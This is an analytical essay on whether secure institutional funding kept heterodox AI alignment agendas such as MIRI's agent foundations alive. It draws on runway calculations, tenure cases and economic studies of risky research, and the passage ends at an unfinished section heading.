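# Secure institutional funding and the survival of heterodox alignment agendas

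## The agendas, the institutes and the funders

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most alignment researchers study existing AI models, adjusting their training, testing the results and looking for ways to catch misbehavior. A few small institutes, funded mainly by philanthropy, have instead pursued mathematical theory that most of the field thought unpromising. The best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for an agent to reason, decide and have goals when it is part of the world it reasons about.

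MIRI's agent-foundations programme turned out to be much less secure than MIRI itself. MIRI closed the team in mid-2024. That December, MIRI (2024) reported reserves of about $16 million, enough for just over two years, and no urgent need for more. By then Abram Demski, a member of the team, had written in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he was out of a job, and he had set up a page where readers could pay for the research directly.

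This raises the question of whether secure funding (money for future work that does not depend on the next evaluation) kept unusual research programmes going when they would otherwise have ended. It also raises the question of whether that security prevented researchers from getting useful feedback, meaning outside information that would rightly have changed what they did next. Both could be true, because ample reserves can sustain a good or a bad idea through years in which almost nobody believes in it.

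### A problem from agent foundations

Alignment researchers use "agenda" to mean a research programme with its own questions, assumptions and standard of progress. One problem in the agent-foundations agenda, for example, is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person trying to predict a computer's output. If the output depends on a coin toss the person did not see, they can only learn the result by observation. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the person already knows everything needed to calculate the answer. Until they do the calculation, a 50% chance of either seems a sensible guess.

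Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a guess, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. In formal logic any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7". The second statement must then be at least as probable as the first, which is certain. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the probability zero. The theory therefore assumes a perfect reasoner who already knows every mathematical truth, and gives no guidance to one who needs time to think. Philosophers had noticed this difficulty by 1950. Some later proposals suspend the law until somebody has proved the implication, but that leaves open which probabilities to use in the meantime.

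Garrabrant and colleagues' answer uses a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that statement's share. The traders are computer programs that must be reasonably fast (technically, they must run in polynomial time). The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

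The digits of π illustrate this condition. Suppose the price of "the nth digit is a 7" stayed at around 30 cents as n grew. A very simple program could sell one share for each digit at that price and pay out a dollar only on the sevens, which are about a tenth of the digits. It would gain an average of 20 cents a share for ever. The condition rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents well before anyone has calculated the digits in question, and nobody needs to write a rule about digits into the reasoner. The prices can still contain isolated mistakes, but not a mistake that some fast program could exploit for ever.

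The paper gives an algorithm that meets the condition and proves that many other properties follow from the condition. For example, a logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and learns to trust its future judgement over its present one. Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledged that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has no way of choosing what to think about, and gains its good properties only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that takes.

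This work bears on AI safety because an AI system operating in the world has to guess at the results of calculations it has no time to run, and some of those may be its own future reasoning or that of a successor it builds. Demski describes the main aim as finding out when an agent that can modify itself will keep its safety-relevant properties, or more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the purpose of such problems was to clear up confusion about ideas like "alignment" itself, so that later developers could see the problem plainly. Nobody at MIRI expected a theorem about π to settle the question of trust. As an analogy, Soares pointed to "The Rocket Alignment Problem", by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people try to reach the Moon before they have Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

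Much of the case for the agenda rests on the analogy. Engineers needed Newton's mechanics to reach the Moon, but it is much less clear that the builders of AI systems need a theory of logical uncertainty, or would use one if they had it.

### What makes an agenda heterodox

A heterodox agenda is one that most researchers and large funders in the field would not choose at the time. MIRI's agent foundations agenda met this definition in 2016, when the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's recent work. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

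Both the time and the field matter in this definition. The question behind logical induction, which I. J. Good discussed in 1950 and Ian Hacking in 1967, would not have seemed odd to a philosopher of probability. It looked strange mainly to people in machine learning, who were making fast progress without answering it.

The orthodoxy has also changed. Paul Christiano, one of the four advisers of 2016, now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano sorts the large majority of current alignment research into three kinds: shaping what models learn in training, preventing malicious behaviour through monitoring and control, and detecting misalignment when it occurs. ARC's work falls outside all three, and Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues it. But the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025),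 is no longer put off by theory as such. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes its award to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiment. Resolution includes agent foundations in a long list of interests and hopes to apply the field's ideas to existing language models, which hardly vindicates MIRI's programme.

An agenda is heterodox if few people would choose to work on it, which is no evidence that it is right or wrong. Their reasons need to be weighed separately. The advisers' point about deep learning is a real argument against agent foundations, and it has become stronger since 2016, because all of today's leading AI systems are built on deep learning. But Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's relevance tentative and had trouble finding people clearly qualified to make one. Christiano, who had thought about the subject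 for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic of them. So the work was unpopular in 2016 partly because of a considered objection and partly because few people had looked at it closely.

### The institutes

MIRI, the oldest of the five groups, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and took its present name in 2013, when it made technical research its main focus. It announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that its top priority had become public communication and policy change, because its leaders had come to doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time.

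CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is tiny by comparison. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Vanessa Kosoy lists two staff, herself and Alex Appel. They work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents from machine learning theory. They hope such a theory could be used to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

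AFFINE (the Agent Foundations Field Network) puts much of its effort into training people. In 2026 it ran a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants. The teachers included Demski and Kosoy, a sign of how small the field is. The organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), describes an attempt to get newcomers to think about the whole alignment problem without worrying about having results to show at the end.

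ARC and Timaeus also do theory, but about the kinds of neural networks that companies build. ARC, which Christiano founded, looks for formal explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does. It aims to predict a network's behaviour by analysing its workings, whereas today researchers can only run the network and observe what it does. Timaeus is a nonprofit that its founders began planning in June 2023. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates the geometry of a network's possible settings to what the network learns. In 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to found Resolution, initially called Sequent.

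These groups are heterodox to different degrees. Agent foundations studies agents in general, however they are built, so an experiment on a present-day model can rarely provide evidence for or against it. A claim about how neural networks learn is easier to test, and a sceptical funder can follow the results.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest relevant funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend or reject them, sometimes after seeking outside advice, as they did with MIRI in 2016.

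The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It gathers applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then pay for the grants. The main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype. Independent assessors recommend grants, guided by Tallinn's stated priorities, though they may also back work outside them. The panel changes from round to round, so unusual work gets a fresh hearing each time, but assessors who supported it one year may not be there the next.

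The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from many people and makes mostly small grants, often to individual researchers. Cryptocurrency donors, such as Vitalik Buterin of the Ethereum network, can give large sums from their private fortunes at once without a committee's approval, but the amount they can give rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices.

Government funding came last. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a £30 million fund called the Alignment Project, whose research areas include learning theory. Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has supported CORAL. Neither source of funding existed in 2013, when MIRI took up agent foundations, so neither could support the agenda in its first decade.

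There are fewer independent funders than the list of names suggests. Many of the grants in SFF's 2026 round combined money from Tallinn with money from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving. MIRI has also been a funder. Kosoy lists it among the sources of a single year's money, along with ARIA, the LTFF, SFF and a donor lottery (in which donors pool their gifts and the winner decides where the money goes). Having five funders protects a group less if those funders talk to one another and read the same critics, because they may all lose interest at about the same time.

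### Why universities and companies offered little

In most sciences, universities are the usual home for theory without an immediate use. Agent foundations fitted badly there because it draws on logic, probability, decision theory and computer science without belonging to any of them. Academic hiring and grant-making depend on specialists who can judge the work, and agent foundations had few. When Open Philanthropy sought outside reviewers for one MIRI paper on machine-checked proofs, it found only one person with a suitable background, who thought the paper technically impressive. Open Philanthropy's staff expected MIRI's work to attract less traditional funding than most other research they might support.

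MIRI was responsible for some of the distance. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that MIRI often communicated in an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

Lack of time was a further obstacle. AFFINE's organisers argue that status and funding both reward legible work, meaning work whose value an outsider can see quickly, and that the only reliable way to produce it in an unsettled field is to accept somebody else's framing of the problem too early. They have an interest in saying so, since their seminar exists to offer an alternative, but a young researcher who needs a publication before the next job application does face this incentive. The incentive also serves a purpose, because legible results are one of the few protections a funder has against paying for years of work that leads nowhere.

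Companies could not use the results, which gave them a simpler reason to stay away. MIRI's newer research in 2018 included looking for more transparent alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. Soares conceded that these alternatives would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon, and guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the work of no practical interest.

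AI companies later hired many alignment researchers, but mostly set them to work on the models the companies were building. Resolution's founders believe that safety research in the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical, and that a researcher who joins with a different plan will find it hard not to be drawn into urgent problems. The founders were explaining why they had started their own organisation, so they were not neutral, but several of them had first-hand experience of the alternatives. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

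## What secure funding means and who has the security

Secure funding does not depend on the next evaluation, so one way to measure a group's funding security is to estimate how much research it could still do, and for how long, if that evaluation went badly. Even money that a funder will probably give next year does not count if it depends on the funder still liking the work.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year and thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the following year. But it planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, and thought it probably would not keep renewing the grant beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Only the first $500,000 was therefore secure, though MIRI could reasonably hope for more.

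The same grant shows that a funder can support research it doubts. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, but gave the money partly to recognise MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and partly because it thought a grant would bring more people into the field. If it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year and probably committed to two years. Because of its doubts, MIRI received less money and less security. A donor can also admire a researcher without reservation and never promise funding beyond the current year.

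Security is also different from wealth. A mathematician with $500,000 spread over five years has far more security than a group of 25 people with a $5 million grant for one year, because the group has no assurance of funding after that year.

Security also differs from freedom to choose problems. A one-year grant of general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, leaves that choice entirely to the researchers, while a ten-year contract to work on a theorem the funder chose gives them a decade of income but no choice. In practice, though, insecurity can reduce freedom by pushing researchers towards problems with quick results.

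### Length, share, conditions and sources

The security of a research budget depends on how long its funders' commitments last, what share of the budget they cover, what conditions they carry, and how many independent funders there are.

A funding commitment needs to last about as long as the research takes to show whether it works. A mathematician who needs three years to find out whether an approach is sound gets limited protection from a one-year grant. A five-year grant that the funder can cancel after any annual review is not much better, since only the first year's money is guaranteed.

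The share of the budget matters because a long commitment that pays for one salary in eight does little to secure the other seven. A funder that covers a large share without a long commitment helps the organization but also leaves it exposed if the funding ends. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reported that the Open Philanthropy grant had raised the year's revenue from $1.23 million to $1.73 million, so one funder supplied 29% of the total. Revenue still did not cover the year's expenses.

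The conditions donors attach to money determine which work it can protect. In 2016 MIRI housed AI Impacts, a forecasting project, and paid for it from a separate fund that donors had given for that purpose. MIRI could not have used that fund to pay a logician if other gifts had stopped. For the same reason, a definition of operating reserves in the Stanford Social Innovation Review includes only unrestricted money.

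Having several funders protects an institute less when they all read the same critics. Suppose each of four funders has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all four leave is one in 625 if their decisions are unrelated, but one in five if they all follow the same critic's advice. Shared sources of wealth create a similar problem. The largest contributors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* include Buterin and two anonymous Ethereum investors, and the fortunes of all three may well fall together. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that weak cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced what it raised.

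### Calculating runway

Runway is how long an organisation can keep spending at its present rate from its reserves and committed income. The formula is:

runway in years = reserves ÷ (yearly spending − committed yearly income)

The amount in brackets is what the organisation has to take out of its reserves each year. When Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI in 2016, MIRI had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve and a budget of about $2 million a year. With no further income, $2.5 million would have lasted 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 years, or 15 months. MIRI (2016) put its runway that September at about 14 months, using a slightly larger budget for the following year. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Operating Reserve Ratio* describes a standard accounting version of this calculation, which divides reserves by annual expenses and multiplies by 12 to get the months covered. This is the same as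 the runway formula with no income.

Committed income can make reserves last longer. Suppose an institute spends $1 million a year, has $1 million in reserve and receives $500,000 a year from each of two funders. If one of them leaves, the institute has to draw $500,000 a year from its reserves, so it can operate without layoffs for 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 years. This is only true if the remaining funder has committed for both years. If that funder has given every year so far but hasn't committed to continue, the secure runway is still one year.

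The formula can also mislead when a commitment is short. Counting Open Philanthropy's $500,000 as yearly income would give MIRI 2.5 ÷ (2 − 0.5), or 20 months. The grant was for only one year, so it is safer to add it to the reserves, which gives (2.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 18 months.

Growth shortens an organization's runway. MIRI (2017) described reserves that were much more solid for its size than in the past, and planned to raise spending from about $1.9 million that year to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. On that plan, its reserves and a further $1.25 million committed by Open Philanthropy would leave about nine months of runway at the start of 2019, or about 21 months from the start of 2018. By a rough calculation, the same money would have supported MIRI at its 2017 size for nearly three years. Hiring was a reasonable use of the money, but it reduced MIRI's runway from a comfortable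 length to an ordinary one.

MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve if it raised nothing more, and projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026. That reserve would last about 1.25 years, the same runway as in 2016, although both the reserve and the budget were about four times larger.

### Soares's threshold

In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would not spend additional time on fundraising if MIRI could operate on $3–4 million a year and had two years of reserves. Those reserves would be $6–8 million, about three times what MIRI had. The annual budget would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and the staff to run the institute. MIRI planned to spend any money beyond that on prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

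Two years is a lot by the standards of other nonprofits. Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* gives three to six months of expenses as a common goal and two years' budget as the upper limit. That advice is meant for charities facing late payments or unexpected building repairs, whereas an institute whose research most funders doubt has to prepare for a long period without new supporters. Still, comparable research groups manage with less. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims for 12 months of reserves, and Forethought sought money in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to extend its runway from mid-December 2026 to June 2027.

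Soares's figure concerned the use of staff time, and MIRI could have survived on much less. MIRI had a twelve-month runway and was in no immediate danger, but thought reaching a higher funding target might let it skip its next summer fundraiser (MIRI 2015). MIRI still aims for at least two years of reserves, so it can hire and start long projects with more confidence. After its December 2025 fundraiser fell short of a $6 million target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for money. Then Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

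An institute above the threshold has more time for research, and its leaders less often have to explain that research to someone who can refuse to fund it.

### Organisation, agenda and researcher

Runway measures how secure an organisation is. The organisation's research agendas, and the people who work on them, may be much more or less secure, because different people decide what happens to them. Funders decide whether an institute gets money. If the money is general support, the institute's leaders decide which agendas get a share, and they usually decide whom to employ. MIRI had two years of reserves in 2024, but these could not protect its agent-foundations team from a decision by MIRI's own leaders.

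An organisation is secure if it can keep paying its bills after its funders turn against it. An agenda is secure if someone will still be funded to work on it after the people who now control its budget lose faith in it. A researcher is secure if they will still be paid to do research after their employer loses interest. Anyone who says that secure funding kept an agenda going needs to show that the agenda itself was secure, and some hypothetical cases illustrate how easily that security can be missing.

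Suppose the director of an institute with five years of reserves, all of it general support, concludes that the main research programme has failed. The institute still has five years of funding, but the programme has only the notice period in its researchers' contracts, unless another institute takes them on. The reserves may even hasten the end, because the director can pay for severance and a new direction without consulting the donors who liked the old one. A poorer institute that lived on yearly gifts from the programme's admirers would find the programme much harder to drop.

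Suppose a researcher has a personal five-year grant and her institute fails in the second year. If she can take the grant elsewhere, she keeps three more years of security that her former employer no longer has. The agenda also survives, but only for as long as she wants to pursue it, and perhaps without the colleagues who used to find her mistakes. If the funder paid the grant through the institute and has to approve a transfer, she faces a new evaluation just after losing her employer, so the grant may protect her less than she thinks.

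An endowment tied to one topic protects an agenda most strongly. If a university invests $20 million and spends 4% of it a year, it has $800,000 a year, enough for four researchers at $200,000 each, for as long as the investments earn enough to sustain that spending. The researchers don't need secure jobs for the agenda to survive, since the university can replace them with others who study the same topic. Even if the university is short of money, it may be unable to spend the fund on anything else. The agenda can still change if the trustees interpret the topic broadly, so that a fund for "the theory of agents" ends up paying for tests of chatbots. If they interpret it strictly, the payments will continue even after everyone who understands the topic has concluded that the research won't produce anything useful.

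An agenda can also be fairly secure even if none of the researchers working on it have secure funding. Five researchers in five countries, each living on one-year grants from a different funder, have no institute and don't know whether they will be funded next year. But their agenda might outlast a well-funded institute, because no single director can end it.

### What tenure protects

Academic tenure is the best-known form of security for a researcher. A tenured professor can normally keep their post until retirement unless the university can show a serious reason for dismissal, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. Tenure does not normally include a research budget, and a dispute at Tufts University shows how much that matters.

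Eight tenured professors at the university's medical school sued over policies introduced between 2016 and 2019. The school expected them to raise half their salaries from outside grants, and it cut the pay or hours of those who fell short. It also tied laboratory space to grant income. Henry Wortis, who had received tenure in 1976, had his salary cut from $190,176 to $97,047 a year and his position reduced from full-time to half-time.

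The state's highest court ruled partly for the professors in *Henry H. Wortis & others vs. Trustees of Tufts College* (Kafker, 2024), holding that the "economic security" promised in their tenure documents was a contractual commitment. That commitment might limit salary cuts, but the documents did not make clear by how much, so the court sent that question back for more evidence. In April 2026, The Tufts Daily reported that a state court had ordered the university to pay nearly $4 million in damages for breaching the contracts.

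The professors lost their claim over laboratory space. Kafker wrote that academic freedom protected their right to choose their research but did not entitle them to particular university-owned space for it. Tufts had continued to offer other space to professors who were applying for grants. A tenured biologist at Tufts could therefore choose an unpopular question and keep the job, but would still have to persuade a funder before running many experiments.

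The sociologist Grit Laudel studied university researchers in three disciplines in the Netherlands and found a related problem. According to a summary of her talk at INGENIO, a research institute in Valencia, researchers often lacked the conditions they needed to change to a new line of research, and the Dutch system tended to delay such changes for all but a small elite.

Tenure ought to do more for a theorist than for a researcher who needs a laboratory. Agent foundations requires little more than a salary, free time and a few colleagues to argue with, so a tenured mathematician could work on it for decades without asking a funder's permission. But tenure would not pay for students or a successor, and the agenda could end when the professor retired. Tenure also comes late. At Tufts, a candidate must first complete seven years of full-time service and satisfy senior colleagues, who would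 be difficult to convince if few of them could judge the subject the candidate had spent those years on.

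## The argument that secure funding protects unusual research

The argument for secure funding runs as follows. Unusual research often fails, and when it succeeds it tends to succeed late. Funders who review it every year or two therefore see the failures first, and many stop paying. Researchers know this and choose safer projects. If their funding were certain to outlast the early failures, more of them would attempt unusual work, and more of that work would survive long enough to succeed.

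Each step is open to dispute. Economists have tested several, mainly on university scientists, whose circumstances differ a good deal from those of a small alignment institute.

### Unusual work pays late and often fails

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They awarded the grant but advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it, had strong evidence within four years that it could work, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the resulting research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso use the case in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) to introduce their study of how funding rules affect what scientists do.

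Capecchi's case supports the argument only in part. The reviewers were wrong about the project, but Capecchi had no secure funding. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended if he had not produced good data in time, and he pursued the project anyway. People also remember the case because it ended in a Nobel Prize. Scientists who ignored similar advice and found nothing are much harder to trace.

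Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, cite broader evidence that papers combining earlier work in new ways are more likely than others to become highly cited, though their impact varies more. Recognition also takes longer and tends to come from outside the authors' field. A funder who asks specialists in that field for an early opinion may therefore underestimate such work.

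Unusual work is not always slow or uncertain, however. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, point out that the Human Genome Project was both very likely to succeed and very valuable. They also mention Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands. His idea involved little technical risk, but it put his career at risk because it contradicted medical opinion.

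The mathematics behind an alignment agenda may not work out, and colleagues may dismiss the agenda even if it does. Secure funding helps in both cases because it gives the researcher an income while the proof is missing or ignored. But a high failure rate doesn't show that unusual research has merit, since bad ideas also fail often. Funding many failures makes sense only if the occasional success is valuable enough to make up for them.

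### Short reviews penalise early failure

The largest body of evidence on this point comes from NIH renewals. The economists Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist's own project, between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can compete to renew the grant at the end of each cycle. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways: whether the results were extreme (very good or very poor), whether the work challenged earlier research or consolidated it, how far the scientist had moved from previous topics, and how much the work differed from what others in the field were studying.

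On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were renewed less often than the safest tenth. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points for standing apart from the field to 11 points for disruptive work, so disruptive grants were about a quarter less likely to be renewed. The gap was larger for new investigators than for established ones.

The penalty may be partly justified, since scientists can be overconfident about their own projects and a public agency has to explain its failures to politicians. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously but suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because, among renewed grants, patents cited papers from risky grants more often than papers from safe ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares the average risky and safe grants that were renewed. A funder needs to know whether the risky grants that reviewers narrowly rejected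 would have done better than the safe ones they narrowly accepted.

In the same data, novel research was more likely than other research to win renewal, although the penalty for risk was steeper among novel projects. Reviewers apparently treated novelty and risk differently, favoring new ideas but penalizing risky projects.

*Peer review* (2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers read mock comments on grant proposals. The comments varied in the risks and weaknesses they mentioned, and the risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did. Funding agencies can add to this caution by the way they combine scores. *Choose Your Moments* explains that they typically take a simple average, which counts against novel ideas because reviewers tend to disagree about them. For example, a proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 3 averages 7.7 and loses to one with three scores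 of 8, even though two of the three reviewers thought it outstanding. Active biomedical researchers who were asked to choose between projects in the same study did not follow the agencies' rule. An agency could therefore remove some of the bias by changing how it combines opinions, without giving anyone a longer grant.

### Researchers foresee the penalty

Reviews do more damage if scientists change their plans in advance to please the reviewers. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that made quick awards for research during the COVID-19 pandemic. In that survey, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. The changes included more ambitious programmes and tests of hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. What people say they would do with complete freedom is only weak evidence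 of what they would do, but the figure is high.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) describes how this caution could spread through a whole funding system. Funders must choose before anyone knows the results, so later applicants model their proposals on successful ones, and research drifts towards whatever people can credibly promise. The essay draws on a practitioner's experience and does not measure this drift.

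People may not believe even an explicit promise to tolerate failure. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, describes 25 branches that Bank of America used to test new products and services. The bank gave the team running the tests a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win the bank's acceptance and would not get it if they failed too often.

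Funders have a good reason to be careful with such promises. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a scientific community that cannot observe how hard its members work or how much risk they take. A project may fail because it was risky or because the researcher made too little effort, so a community that is generous to people who fail may also be generous to people who do very little. Paying for hours worked, as law firms do, might give scientists more security and encourage them to take risks, but the funder would then have to monitor them. Bergstrom told FQxI's *Risky Business* that he would not want anybody "looking over my shoulder and counting face time".

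A further objection is that some people will choose a heterodox agenda whatever the incentives. Anyone who joined MIRI to work on agent foundations, for example, had probably already turned away from a more conventional career. Secure funding affects how long such people can continue more than it affects what they choose to work on. Fear of the next review may still help explain why so few others join them.

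### What assured funding changes

The argument concludes that assured funding solves the problem, and a small example shows when it does. Suppose standard work produces a result worth 1 in each of two periods. An unusual project produces nothing in the first period and has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 8 in the second.

| Arrangement | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Standard work in both periods | 1 + 1 = 2 |
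| Unusual project; funding ends after a barren first period | 0 |
| Unusual project; funding is assured, and a check after the first period sends failed projects back to standard work | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 |
| Unusual project; funding is assured, but nobody checks | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |

If funding ends after a first period without results, a sensible researcher will never start the unusual project, and the funder gets an output of 2 from standard work when it could have had 2.4. Assured funding doesn't solve this by itself, because a researcher who continues the unusual project regardless produces 1.6 on average, less than standard work would have. Four in five of these projects will fail, so secure funding helps only if somebody notices which ones in time for the researcher to do something else.

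This conclusion depends on the project's chance of success. If that chance were above 25%, the project would be worth more than 2 even without a check. People who believe in an agenda usually rate its chances higher than its critics do, so they may sincerely see less need for anyone to check it.

The table also assumes that the check is always right. Stopping a project that would have succeeded loses 7, because the researcher produces 1 instead of 8. Letting a failed project continue loses only 1. If the check wrongly stopped more than about 29% of the good projects, the unusual project would be worth less than standard work, even if the check caught every failure. A check no better than a coin toss would reduce the value to 1.3, which is worse than having no check. Feedback from people who do not understand an agenda can therefore be worse than none, and a researcher would be better off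 ignoring it, as Capecchi did.

### Manso's model

The example leaves out a problem for any real funder, who can see a researcher's results but not what the researcher was trying to do. Manso's model includes this problem. In each of two periods, a researcher can idle, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one.

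A hypothetical example shows why the new method can be worth trying. Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. A first attempt with the new method then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. If that attempt succeeds, the method is probably good, and its chance of succeeding again rises to about 0.79.

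A researcher who tries the new method, keeps it after a success and abandons it after a failure can expect 0.42 successes in the first period and 0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5, or about 0.62, in the second. The total is about 1.04, compared with 1 for using the conventional method twice. The researcher expects to lose 0.08 successes in the first period but to gain about 0.12 in the second by using what the first result showed.

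A funder who rewards success in the first period encourages the researcher to use the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed straight away. Manso proves that the cheapest contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success on its own. It pays for success in the second period, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The later reward also gives the researcher a reason not to idle.

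The contract even pays for early failure if two conditions hold. The new method must be so risky that an early failure is better evidence that the researcher tried it than two successes would be, and the researcher must need an extra incentive to give up the conventional method.

The funder has to commit to all this in advance. A series of one-period contracts can never get the researcher to try the new method as cheaply, and if the method takes enough extra effort, such contracts can't do so at all. A bonus for early success would send the researcher back to the conventional method, and a bonus for early failure would encourage idling. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of such a commitment.

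But job security is not always best, even in the model. The threat of dismissal discourages idling as well as exploration. If researchers are mainly tempted to play it safe, the funder should keep some of them on after a failure, even when dismissing them would save money. If they are mainly tempted to idle, the funder should dismiss more people than it otherwise would. The general case for security therefore depends partly on which temptation is stronger among the people who receive it.

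Manso also considers a funder who can judge the first period's results better than the researcher can. If the funder keeps that judgement private, the researcher cannot know whether to continue or go back, and so cannot follow the plan that made exploration worthwhile. The funder therefore has to share its judgement without punishing the researcher for bad results. The model supports combining security with feedback.

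The argument assumes that the funder and the researcher will both recognise a success. This is reasonable for a company testing a product, but much less so for a funder and a theorist who disagree about whether a theorem has any bearing on AI safety.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, runs a programme that resembles Manso's contract. It usually appoints scientists for five years at a time and typically renews them at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so scientists can drop an approach that isn't working. If it decides against renewal, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. An R01 grant, by contrast, usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project.

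Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants, especially from the NIH. The Howard Hughes scientists already had more highly cited papers when the institute chose them. To allow for this, the economists dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

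By their preferred estimate, appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It roughly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences. The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had published before their appointment. Part of that increase reflects their larger output, but if the institute had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more hits without more flops. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics than the prize winners did, which again suggests they were exploring.

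The benefits appeared only four or five years after appointment. For about the first three years, the two groups' output was much the same, so a funder who compared them at that point would have concluded that the extra security had achieved nothing.

The institute still reviewed its scientists, however, and ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Investigators thought the first review was lax, and the data support this view, since a scientist's output had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. Each scientist submitted only five papers, although the average investigator had published 29 in the first five years, so they had little to gain from writing many minor ones. They then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists from outside the programme, and every year they met other investigators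 who could criticise it.

The study tests a package of long-term funding, freedom, expert criticism and a strict later review, so it cannot separate the effect of security from the rest. The institute's generous research budgets further complicate the comparison, since its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure of productivity if really creative ideas are scarce. They also acknowledge that the selection panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new anyway.

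### Before and after tenure

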